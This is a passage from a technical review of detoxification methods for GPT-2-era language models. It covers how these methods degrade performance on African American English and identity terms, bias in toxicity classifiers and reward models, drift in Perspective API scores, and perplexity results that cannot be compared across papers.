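Raters who don't know a dialect may mistake its grammar for errors or its ordinary expressions for insults, in which case their ratings would repeat the classifier's bias instead of correcting it. Earlier researchers tried to reduce this problem by telling raters a text's likely dialect. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not. They argue that a language model has no identity and so can't safely use slurs that a group has reclaimed. This argument is reasonable for slurs, but it doesn't cover harmless dialect.

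Larger studies would also burden the raters. In a survey during the work, 62% of Welbl and colleagues' raters said at least once that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it.

### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies replace human raters with a language model. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 to 2, with instructions to ignore relevance and coherence with the context. To check its reliability, the researchers had it score the same 250 continuations three times, which tests whether its scores are consistent but not whether they match human ratings.

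The fluency scores in the main results of CausalDetox also come from GPT-4o-mini, but Wang and colleagues ran a small human check using 60 prompts and LLaMA-3-8B. Two of the paper's authors rated the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of about three outputs in 60, and fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. The GPT-4o-mini scores showed no loss of fluency, averaging 1.46 over the same three datasets both before and after detoxification.

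The toxicity figures of 0.240 and 0.184 may contain an error, or some ratings may be missing. Two yes-or-no ratings for each of 60 outputs must average to a multiple of 1/120, and neither figure matches one after rounding.

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hate speech politely and then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. Toxicity probability for the kinds of abuse in the training data fell from 0.54 to 0.18, but Dist-2 fell from 0.43 to 0.22 and output perplexity rose from 17.53 to 21.45. They suspect the outputs have become more like templates and acknowledge they lack a systematic human evaluation, which would be especially useful here.

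*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) reports a larger human study of a related task, rewriting toxic sentences. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote 60 sentences twice, once freely and once changing only the words marked as harmful. Each of the 31 raters compared all 60 pairs. Free rewriting won on 39 sentences and limited rewriting on 15, with no clear winner on six. Fluency was the main reason for only 6% of the choices. Raters who preferred limited rewriting mostly said that the other version changed too much, while those who preferred free rewriting most often said that the other version was still harmful.

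The raters' preferences also depended on how toxic the sentence was. For strongly toxic sentences, limited rewriting won 14 comparisons and free rewriting won 13. For mildly toxic ones, free rewriting won 26 to 1. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged the same pairs and also chose free rewriting more often overall, but their choices barely differed between strongly and mildly toxic sentences. A language model's judgments can therefore match people's overall preference without showing which kinds of sentence each method handles better.

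## What detoxified models lose on minority dialects and identity terms

Researchers disagree about whether detoxification weakens GPT-2 on harmless text. Gehman and colleagues found almost no damage. On a test set of web text, the perplexity of GPT-2 Small rose only from 18.04 to 18.57 after DAPT, and to 19.00 with a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, the largest increase they measured. On the non-toxic part of the test set, the corresponding values were 20.25, 20.79 and 21.38. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested similar methods on tweets in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* and found that perplexity rose much more, especially on tweets that mention minorities or use African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken mainly by African Americans.

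Both findings can be true because web text contains so little AAE that it barely affects an average. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that AAE makes up 0.07% of the documents in the C4 web-text collection. If the test set of Gehman and colleagues had the same share, and detoxification made perplexity on AAE a hundred times higher without affecting anything else, perplexity on the whole set would rise only from 18.04 to 18.10. Gehman and colleagues' perplexity results also leave out PPLM, which had reduced toxicity more than DAPT in their benchmark.

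### The same tweet in two dialects

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. For training they used Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments also used to train DExperts, and dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had labelled toxic.

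Xu and colleagues' main test set pairs AAE tweets with versions that people had rewritten in White-Aligned English (WAE). Both versions have the same meaning, so a difference in perplexity comes from the wording and not the subject. They used Perspective to separate toxic pairs from non-toxic ones. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing at least one of 26 identity terms, such as "gay", "latina" and "muslim".

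After detoxification, perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, and less on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English (WAE). It rose disproportionately on non-toxic tweets that were in African American English (AAE) or contained identity terms. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms.

GPT-2 was already worse at AAE before detoxification, with about three times the perplexity it had on WAE. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher models also had higher perplexity on African American-aligned tweets than on white-aligned tweets at every model size. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found the largest gaps in verb phrases. The models it tested seemed to handle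 "ain't" and double negation, but they did poorly on features that look like mainstream English but mean something slightly different.

Detoxification can greatly widen this gap. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio of AAE perplexity to WAE perplexity rose from about 3 to almost 400.

GeDi raises its estimate that a text is non-toxic to a power $\omega$, which helps explain such a steep rise. Ignoring the rescaling that follows, the ratio $R$ between the two perplexities grows exponentially:

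$$R(\omega) \approx R(0)\, e^{\omega d},$$

where $d$ is the average difference between the logarithms of GeDi's estimates for WAE and AAE tokens. A rise from 3 to 400 requires $\omega d$ to be 4.9. At GeDi's default $\omega$ of 30, average estimates of 0.94 for WAE and 0.80 for AAE would be enough. A classifier with that bias would still consider both dialects mostly harmless.

In their main perplexity comparison, Xu and colleagues set GeDi's $\omega$ to 0.3, a hundredth of the default, because the default made perplexity almost infinite. The GeDi results in that comparison are therefore for a much weaker version than the one in the usual toxicity benchmarks.

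Part of the damage may also come from a domain shift unrelated to toxicity, since the methods learned from news comments and the test used tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this shift probably explains some of the rise in perplexity. If AAE tweets differ more from news comments than WAE tweets do, training on any comments could widen the gap. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on a random sample of comments would show by how much, but the paper doesn't include this control. Domain shift is a less convincing explanation for GeDi, which compares toxic comments with non-toxic ones, so features common to all comments should largely cancel out.

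### What crowdworkers noticed

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could see the difference. They used the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets as prompts and generated 30 tokens after each. For each example, three crowdworkers compared a detoxified model's continuation with one from plain GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic and which better matched the prompt's style.

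All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually reduced quality too. More than 80% of the workers found GeDi less topical than GPT-2, and every method except DAPT was less fluent. Quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts, and topicality dropped the most. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE ones.

In one published example of the problem, the prompt describes someone confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman and telling him "I may be a virgin". PPLM continued the WAE version with "in order to get him to leave me alone", which fits the scene. It continued the AAE version, which capitalizes "Virgin", with "in heaven". GeDi continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

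With only 50 prompts per dialect, the exact differences between methods are uncertain. Some workers may also have been unfamiliar with AAE, and their instructions didn't mention dialect, but unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain why the detoxified models lost by more on AAE. Workers who couldn't judge a continuation would presumably have chosen roughly at random, which would have moved the results towards an even split.

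### Filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern without steering or fine-tuning, in the models they trained from scratch on C4 after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The table gives each model's loss, which is the logarithm of its fixed-text perplexity:

| Model | Web text scoring below 0.1 | Web text scoring 0.5 or more | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
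| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Documents above 0.2 removed | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Documents above 0.1 removed | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Documents above 0.05 removed | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The strictest filter leaves the large model about as good overall as the 417-million-parameter model. The filtered model is slightly better than the smaller one on clean web text and Wikipedia, but much worse on toxic text. It is also worse on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word. Its accuracy is 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for the smaller model and 50.1% for the unfiltered large one.

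Much of this damage seems avoidable. Removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.1 barely changes the loss on clean web text and reduces toxicity on non-toxic prompts nearly as much as the strictest filter. This looser filter also discards far fewer documents, so some of the strictest filter's extra damage may come from less varied training data.

Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering raised the model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. It also raised the loss more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. The largest increase among ethnic groups was for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best. Filtering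 therefore created new disparities.

For dialect, they used 10,000 tweets from each of two groups that an automatic method had identified as AAE or WAE with a probability above 0.8. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on WAE, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Filtering raised the loss more on AAE than on WAE. These tweets are not translations of each other, so differences in subject could contribute to the gap, but the result agrees with the one from paired tweets.

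### Toxic text after AAE prompts

A model that handles AAE badly could also produce more toxic text in reply to it. Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts and obtained different answers from Perspective and from human raters:

| Training data | Prompt dialect | Toxicity probability | Average human toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | AAE | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | WAE | 0.59 | 0.10 |
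| Strictest filter | AAE | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest filter | WAE | 0.14 | 0.04 |

As measured by Perspective, filtering reduces toxicity for both dialects, but toxic text remains more common after AAE prompts. Human ratings are similar for the two dialects, which suggests that some of the difference comes from bias in Perspective.

The human study was too small to show that toxicity rates are equal after AAE and WAE prompts. It covered 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. For the unfiltered model, the standard errors were 0.04 for AAE and 0.02 for WAE, so the 95% interval for the difference (AAE minus WAE) runs from about −0.08 to +0.10. The true rate could be almost twice as high after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. The raters may also share some of the classifier's bias, because their instructions did not mention dialect.

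### How toxicity data become biased

Perspective gives AAE higher toxicity scores than WAE. In the tweets that Welbl and colleagues used, the average score was 0.36 for AAE and 0.26 for WAE, and 27.9% of AAE tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of WAE tweets. Gehman and colleagues found a weaker link in web text. The correlation between a text's toxicity score and its estimated likelihood of being AAE was 0.16 for their prompts and 0.21 for the original human continuations. A higher average does not prove bias by itself, since the two sets of tweets could differ in rudeness.

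Earlier research on the training data gives better reasons to suspect bias. In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed that annotators who don't know African American English (AAE) often mistake harmless expressions for abuse. A classifier trained on their labels learns the same mistake. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues described how classifiers overrate the toxicity of harmless statements that mention minorities, such as "I'm a gay man".

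The problem with identity terms can arise even if every label is correct. Suppose 5% of all comments are toxic, but 30% of those containing "gay" are, because people who post abuse often target gay people. A classifier that relies heavily on single words may give a harmless sentence a toxicity score of 0.30 if it contains "gay" and 0.05 if it doesn't. If a language model is trained to lower this score with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal model makes the sentence with "gay" $e^{(0.30-0.05)/0.1}$, or about 12, times less likely relative to the other sentence than it was in the original model. Fixing this requires adding more harmless comments that mention gay people to the dataset, or making the classifier rely less on single words.

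Detoxification methods pass on the bias in toxicity labels in different ways. DAPT trains on text labelled non-toxic, which contains too little AAE and too few mentions of minorities, so the model gradually loses its ability to model both. PPLM, GeDi and output filtering use a classifier or a second language model that rates such text as more likely to be toxic. Xu and colleagues therefore expect any method that learns from biased labels to have the same problem, and the problem to get worse as detoxification gets stronger.

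They argue that the people affected may have to switch to WAE to be understood, or find that a system won't discuss their identity. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

### Why a biased filter can look harmless

Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their perplexity test because filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities. But it does change how often each text reaches the user, and Welbl and colleagues show how to calculate the loss of the model and filter together. Their result gives reason for caution when using perplexity to test for bias.

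Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens. A filter accepts the text with probability $c(x)$, which is never lower than some small number $\varepsilon$, and the program draws new texts until the filter accepts one. The probability that $x$ is the final output is

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p(x')\,c(x').$$

$Z$ is the average acceptance rate, so it cannot exceed 1, and dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. Since $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, it follows that $p_{\text{filtered}}(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$. Taking logarithms, changing the sign and dividing by $n$ gives

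$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_{\text{filtered}}(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon.$$

The filter can therefore add at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$ to the loss per token, however biased it is. For 20-token texts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.115 nats, so perplexity can rise by no more than 12%.

Suppose 1% of a model's output is in AAE, and a filter accepts one in ten AAE texts and all other texts. The share of AAE falls to about 0.1%, yet perplexity on AAE rises by only 12%. The contrast is even greater with longer texts and a stricter filter: if the texts have 500 tokens and the filter accepts one AAE text in a hundred million, AAE falls to about one text in ten billion, but perplexity on it rises by less than 4%. Perplexity rises so little because the loss spreads the effect of rejecting a whole text over all its tokens.

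Welbl and colleagues also calculated upper limits on how much real filters increase the loss. Picking the least toxic of four samples adds at most 0.09 to 0.13 to the loss on each group they tested. A filter that flagged every text about actresses could also produce small numbers, so these limits don't show that the filter treats the groups alike.

The same caution applies to filtered training data. If a model matched its training data perfectly, filtering its output and training a new model on the result would have the same effect as filtering the original data. A model trained on filtered data could therefore have the same small rise in loss and the same missing subjects. A large rise in loss on one group's text is evidence of bias, but a small rise doesn't show that the model is fair. To find out whether a dialect has disappeared from the output, researchers would need to count how often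 the model writes it.

### Would a fairer classifier remove the trade-off?

Welbl and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between low toxicity and good coverage of minorities may be avoidable, particularly if researchers develop less biased classifiers. This is plausible, because a perfect classifier would reject only toxic text, and harmless African American English would then make up a slightly larger share of the filtered text. Later work supports parts of the argument, but no study has tested it fully.

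Faal and colleagues came closest to removing the difference between groups with Reinforce-Detoxify, the PPO method whose reward model also learns to recognise which identities a comment mentions. GPT-2 Small's toxicity probability was 0.447 on prompts about African Americans and 0.374 on prompts about European Americans. Reinforce-Detoxify reduced both to about 0.018, while DAPT reduced them to 0.248 and 0.208.

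The two methods also affected output perplexity differently. DAPT raised it by 13% for women and 3% for men, and by 11% for Latino Americans and 5% for European Americans. This is roughly the pattern that Welbl and colleagues found with filtered training data. With Reinforce-Detoxify, the difference between women and men was smaller, and perplexity fell for the three minority ethnic groups, possibly because the text about them became more predictable. But Reinforce-Detoxify raised perplexity by 34% on prompts about religion, compared with 9% for DAPT.

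The differences from DAPT could come from PPO itself rather than the special reward model, because Faal and colleagues did not train a second model with PPO and an ordinary toxicity classifier. They also did not test AAE.

In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) tried a different remedy, UDDIA, which keeps PPLM's toxicity classifier and adds a separate goal of making word choice depend less on gender. During generation, it adjusts only the network's bias terms, the constants that layers add to their results. If a continuation's perplexity exceeds a set limit, UDDIA regenerates it, adjusting fewer layers.

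They took 175 prompts containing a gendered word and made a second version of each by swapping the gender, for example from "she" to "he". The table shows how much output perplexity differed between the two versions on GPT-2 Large. The last column, calculated for this report, divides this gap by the method's overall perplexity.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Perplexity gap between genders | Gap relative to perplexity |
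|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.714 | 24.57 | 5.50 | 22% |
| DAPT | 0.526 | 32.57 | 6.35 | 19% |
| PPLM | 0.709 | 34.95 | 10.46 | 30% |
| DExperts | 0.197 | 30.82 | 6.26 | 20% |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 0.283 | 22.84 | 2.84 | 12% |
| UDDIA, toxicity and gender | 0.100 | 22.72 | 3.10 | 14% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that detoxification methods widen the perplexity gap between groups. DAPT, PPLM and DExperts all widen it in absolute terms. But DAPT and DExperts also raise perplexity for both genders, and as a proportion of that higher perplexity, the gap is slightly smaller than in plain GPT-2. Only PPLM clearly makes the gap worse.

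The gender goal doesn't explain UDDIA's smaller perplexity gap either, because the gap is even smaller without that goal. The limit on perplexity is a more likely reason because it removes the extreme values that can create a large gap. Adding the gender goal did show that fairness and low toxicity can improve together, at least for gender. It reduced the difference in toxicity between the two versions of a prompt from 24.6 to 15.4 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for plain GPT-2. It also cut toxicity probability from 0.283 to 0.100.

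### Newer reward models

Classifiers still seem to be unfair to AAE, as they were in 2021. Fairer ones might have solved the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Developers often use these scores as the reward in PPO. Some of the 17 were DPO-trained models, which can also serve as reward models.

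The researchers translated 1,843 sets of prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) using fixed rules that AAE speakers had checked. A reward model is accurate if it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate in AAE, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Some of the errors affect safety. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred an answer that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

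The evidence that reward models score AAE itself lower is more mixed. On the translated texts, all 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream version. But translation by rule can produce awkward sentences, and AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one set of rules at only 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of real AAE texts and human translations into mainstream English. On these, six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream version, nine gave significantly higher scores to the AAE version, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited because the texts had no prompts, and reward models normally score answers to a prompt.

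Reward models are therefore still less reliable on AAE, but not all of them penalize it. The 17 models also score more than toxicity, so the results can't show how a toxicity classifier trained today would affect GPT-2.

### PPO, Quark and DPO remain untested on AAE

A limited search found no published measurement of how well a model detoxified with PPO, Quark or DPO handles AAE, though one may exist. This gap is serious because PPO and Quark have produced some of the largest reported reductions in toxicity on GPT-2.

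There are reasons to expect bias in all three. Lu and colleagues trained both Quark and their PPO baseline against Perspective, which gives AAE higher toxicity scores. In the DPO study by Lee and colleagues, PPLM generated the toxic continuations that the model learned to avoid. If PPLM's classifier associates AAE with toxicity, those continuations may have contained too much AAE.

The size of the effect is hard to predict, but the theory of the KL penalty gives a rough idea. Welbl and colleagues found average Perspective scores of 0.36 for AAE tweets and 0.26 for WAE tweets. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best solution makes an AAE tweet with the average score $e^{(0.36-0.26)/0.1}$, or 2.7, times less likely relative to a WAE tweet with the average score. If both tweets have 20 tokens, the ratio of their perplexities rises by only $e^{1/20}$, or 5%. A perplexity test like that of Xu and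 colleagues could therefore find little change even if AAE had become much rarer in the output. Real training could do more damage, since suppressing one expression can also affect related ones.

A more informative test would measure which dialect the model predicts after an AAE prompt. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) splits paired texts into a context and a continuation, and measures perplexity for all four combinations of AAE and standard English. A model that treats the dialects equally should assign lower perplexity to AAE continuations after AAE contexts, and to standard continuations after standard contexts. GPT-2 might fail this test even without detoxification, given how poorly it predicts AAE, so researchers would need to test the same model before and after detoxification. They would also need to count how often the model continues AAE prompts in AAE.

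## Whether results from different papers can be compared

No study has run all the main detoxification methods on the same prompts, so any overall ranking has to combine numbers from different papers. Many papers do this by copying older results into their tables next to new ones. These numbers are not comparable because the measurements of both toxicity and perplexity have changed.

### A toxicity scale that moved

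Google retrained Perspective repeatedly and never let researchers call an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending old texts to the API again. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023:

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
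| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the human continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. The paper gives 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts don't support it. About 10,300 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

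Many of these changes in toxicity scores corrected mistakes. The 2020 version of the classifier gave 0.87 to a prompt about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, and the 2023 version gave it 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for unusual swear words that the old version had missed. Some of the toxicity in the early results was therefore classifier error, and a method could improve its score in 2021 by avoiding harmless words.

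The standard test set of 10,000 non-toxic prompts is fairly safe from this problem. Only 0.3% of non-toxic prompts were relabelled toxic, or about 30 in a set of that size. But nearly half of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 no longer count as toxic, so if a study uses the old labels, its toxic prompts are milder than they seem. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels as well as the continuation scores, language models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts.

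The scores of detoxified models also changed. UDDIA, which adjusts only GPT-2's bias terms, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Google that would explain the drop.

GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.520 in the 2021 DExperts study and 0.257 in Deng and Raffel's 2023 results. A method that had no effect in 2023 would therefore have appeared to halve toxicity if a researcher had compared it with the 2021 baseline.

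A fixed correction can't make the old scores comparable with new ones, because the change in Perspective affected some methods more than others. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods, and DAPT looked less toxic. UDDIA's published score was 0.018 higher than DExperts'. If Deng and Raffel's later score of 0.201 for DExperts comes from a similar version of Perspective, the gap is now about 0.035.

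Rankings can also change when the same text is rescored. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had scored 37 models with Perspective by early 2023. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text that April, about six months after the benchmark's launch, 13 models got a different share of toxic continuations and 24 changed rank. The toxic share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places because other models had moved past it.

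HELM's toxicity numbers aren't comparable with those in detoxification papers, because HELM uses five continuations per prompt instead of 25 and a different Perspective score. Perspective returns a score for the whole text and scores for parts of it. HELM uses the score for the first part, while the RealToxicityPrompts studies use the score for the whole text.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' continuations with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the text at the same time. They would not consider results safely comparable if the text was unpublished.

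### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will be available for rescoring only until December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and for higher limits in February. Rescoring 250,000 continuations, the standard number for one method, takes about three days at the basic limit of one request per second.

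Hartmann and colleagues examined how researchers had used Perspective in 241 papers. Of these, 18 criticise the tool, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data. They argue that using one classifier for both training and evaluation hides its errors. They give DExperts as an example of a method with training labels from Perspective, but Liu and colleagues trained its experts on comments that people had labelled, and used Perspective to choose training text only for the DAPT baseline.

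The Perspective toxicity classifier was found to score only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A 20-token continuation fits easily within that limit, but the 1,000-token continuations in the LTLA study would run to several thousand characters. Unless the researchers split them up, most of each text did not count towards its toxicity score.

Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a record of them. The release contains identifiers and scores, but users have to get the texts from the original datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's, but they can't use the release to score text from a new model. A conversion between the two classifiers' scores based on existing datasets may also not hold for detoxified output, where Welbl and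 colleagues found that Perspective's high scores were much less reliable.

Recent studies do not all measure toxicity with the same classifier. UniDetox, CausalDetox and the DPO study by Yang, Sondej and colleagues used Detoxify. Chaudhary and colleagues used toxic-bert. Saglam and Kalogerias used Perspective for their main results and Detoxify as a check, and the LTLA study used only Perspective.

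Toxicity scores from different classifiers can't be compared directly. When Detoxify and Perspective score the same text, TIDE's score is 27% lower on Detoxify and RAD's is 42% lower, so no single factor converts one scale into the other.

Hartmann and colleagues don't think any of the alternatives to Perspective is good enough. Detoxify was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and its documentation warns of bias against minorities. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harm in the prompt, so two studies may use different definitions. Detoxify still has a clear advantage for comparing methods over time, because anyone can keep an unchanging copy of the model.

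### Two perplexity scales in one table

Output perplexity for the same model can differ widely between papers, even though the usual scoring model, GPT-2 XL, is public and fixed, which should make the measure easier to reproduce. For GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 25.45, while Lu and colleagues report 11.31 in the Quark paper. Both used the same 10,000 prompts, the same sampling rule and GPT-2 XL as the scoring model.

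Lu and colleagues say they took every baseline except PPO from the DExperts paper. Their toxicity and diversity scores for GPT-2 match that paper, as do their perplexities for PPLM, GeDi, DAPT and DExperts. Only the perplexity of plain GPT-2 differs. Their table therefore seems to mix two perplexity scales, with GPT-2, PPO and Quark on a new one and the other four methods on the one from the DExperts paper.

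PPO raises perplexity by 26% over the base model and DExperts by 27%, each measured on its own scale, even though PPO's perplexity of 14.27 is less than half of DExperts' 32.41. That the two methods affect perplexity about equally is an inference, since nobody has published DExperts' perplexity on Quark's scale. It also assumes that the two scales differ by a constant factor, but the factor is 2.3 in the toxicity experiments and 2.6 in the same papers' experiments on positive and negative sentiment, where GPT-2 has a perplexity of 29.28 on DExperts' scale and 11.42 on Quark's.

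(The sentiment results contain another discrepancy. For steering towards positive text, Lu and colleagues list DExperts at 25.83, while Liu and colleagues had reported 45.83. Someone probably mistyped a digit.)

The cause of the lower base figure is unclear. The appendix of the Quark paper doesn't explain it, and the instructions in Lu and colleagues' code repository say only that a separate script computes perplexity. The averaging method may be the cause. Liu and colleagues take the mean perplexity over all continuations, which a few garbled texts can raise a lot. Averaging the logarithms and then converting back gives such texts much less weight.

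For averaging alone to explain the gap, GPT-2's continuations would have to vary a great deal. If the logarithms of their perplexities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\text{mean of perplexities}}{\text{perplexity from the mean logarithm}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

A ratio of 25.45 to 11.31 requires a $\sigma$ of about 1.27. Roughly a third of the continuations would then have a perplexity below 3.2 or above 40. That is a wide spread for ordinary GPT-2 text, although a few extreme values could produce the same ratio. Removing outliers before averaging, or counting the prompt's tokens, might also affect the ratio.

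If the papers do average perplexity differently, dividing by the base model's perplexity doesn't make their results fully comparable. Suppose that ten continuations from the base model each have a perplexity of 20, and that detoxification garbles one of them, raising its perplexity to 500. The arithmetic mean rises from 20 to 68, an increase of 240%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a rise from 20 to 27.6, an increase of 38%. The first increase is about six times the second for the same damage, so PPO's 26% and DExperts' 27% needn't mean equal damage.

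Later papers have continued to mix perplexity scales. Deng and Raffel also list GPT-2 Large at 11.31. Random sampling is unlikely to give the same value to two decimal places, so they probably copied it. If so, RAD's 21% rise in perplexity is correct only if they computed RAD's perplexity the same way Lu and colleagues did. The LTLA study's full results mix the scales the other way round, listing a base model at 25.57 next to PPO at 14.27 and Quark at 12.47. A reader could conclude that training against a toxicity score roughly halves perplexity, but both methods raised it in the original experiment.

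### DExperts beside its own base model

Comparisons are safer when one team generates and scores text from every model. Several studies did this for both GPT-2 Large and DExperts:

| Study | Prompts and settings | GPT-2 Large | DExperts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10,000 non-toxic, up to 20 tokens, temperature 1 | 25.45 | 32.41 | 1.27 |
| Yang, Yi and colleagues (UDDIA) | 350 with a gendered word | 24.57 | 30.82 | 1.25 |
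| Wu and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts, up to 48 tokens, temperature 1 | 9.58 | 22.83 | 2.38 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues (DeStein) | 10,000, half of them toxic | 27.25 | 74.45 | 2.73 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,199 "challenging", temperature 0.1 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 1.01 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,199 "challenging", temperature 1 | 7.66 | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues (Quark) | same 10,000 as Liu and colleagues | 11.31 | copied | – |
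| Yidou-Weng and colleagues (LTLA) | same 10,000 as Liu and colleagues | 25.57 | copied | – |

The perplexity reported for the same unmodified model ranges from 4.13 to 27.25. Temperature and length explain some of this variation, because a low temperature favours predictable words, and later words in a longer continuation are easier to predict from the added context. Neither explains the perplexity of 11.31, or why GPT-2 has a perplexity of only 7.66 on the challenging prompts at temperature 1.

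The DExperts numbers in these studies were measured anew, not copied from earlier papers. Li, Jiang and colleagues reran the method. Wu and colleagues used longer continuations and only four per prompt, so earlier results would not have been comparable with theirs. Yang, Yi and colleagues tested on prompts they had partly rewritten.

Two studies find that DExperts raises perplexity by about a quarter, and two find that perplexity more than doubles. Toxic prompts could explain some of the difference in the DeStein study, since they give the steering more to change. Some implementations may also add the experts before discarding improbable words, which would let nonsense words through and raise perplexity sharply. At a temperature of 0.1, DExperts has almost no effect, so it barely raises perplexity.

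PPO's effect on perplexity is more consistent. It raised perplexity by 26% in the Quark study and by 23% in the study by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also compared PPO with DExperts and found nearly the same toxicity, but almost twice the perplexity with DExperts. Both studies favor PPO, but this comparison is better evidence than the Quark table. However, it comes from one study that used one setting of DExperts, and PPO could be about equal to the version of DExperts that Liu and colleagues ran.

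### Fluency ratings that did not repeat

Human ratings don't depend on a perplexity script, but they have been hard to reproduce as well. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, repeated the fluency part of the DExperts rating study. They recruited 96 people on Prolific, another site for small online tasks, who judged the same 960 pairs of continuations, with three people per pair. The table gives the share of judgments in which DExperts was the more fluent:

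| DExperts against | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 30% | 39% |
| DAPT | 26% | 42% |
| PPLM | 37% | 47% |
| GeDi | 36% | 45% |

The new raters chose "equally fluent" less often, so all four shares went up. Dinkar and colleagues conclude that they could not reproduce the original results, partly because the correlation between the two columns (0.8) is not statistically significant. But that test can't show much with only four comparisons, because even a perfect match in rank order would have a p-value of 0.08 in an exact test.

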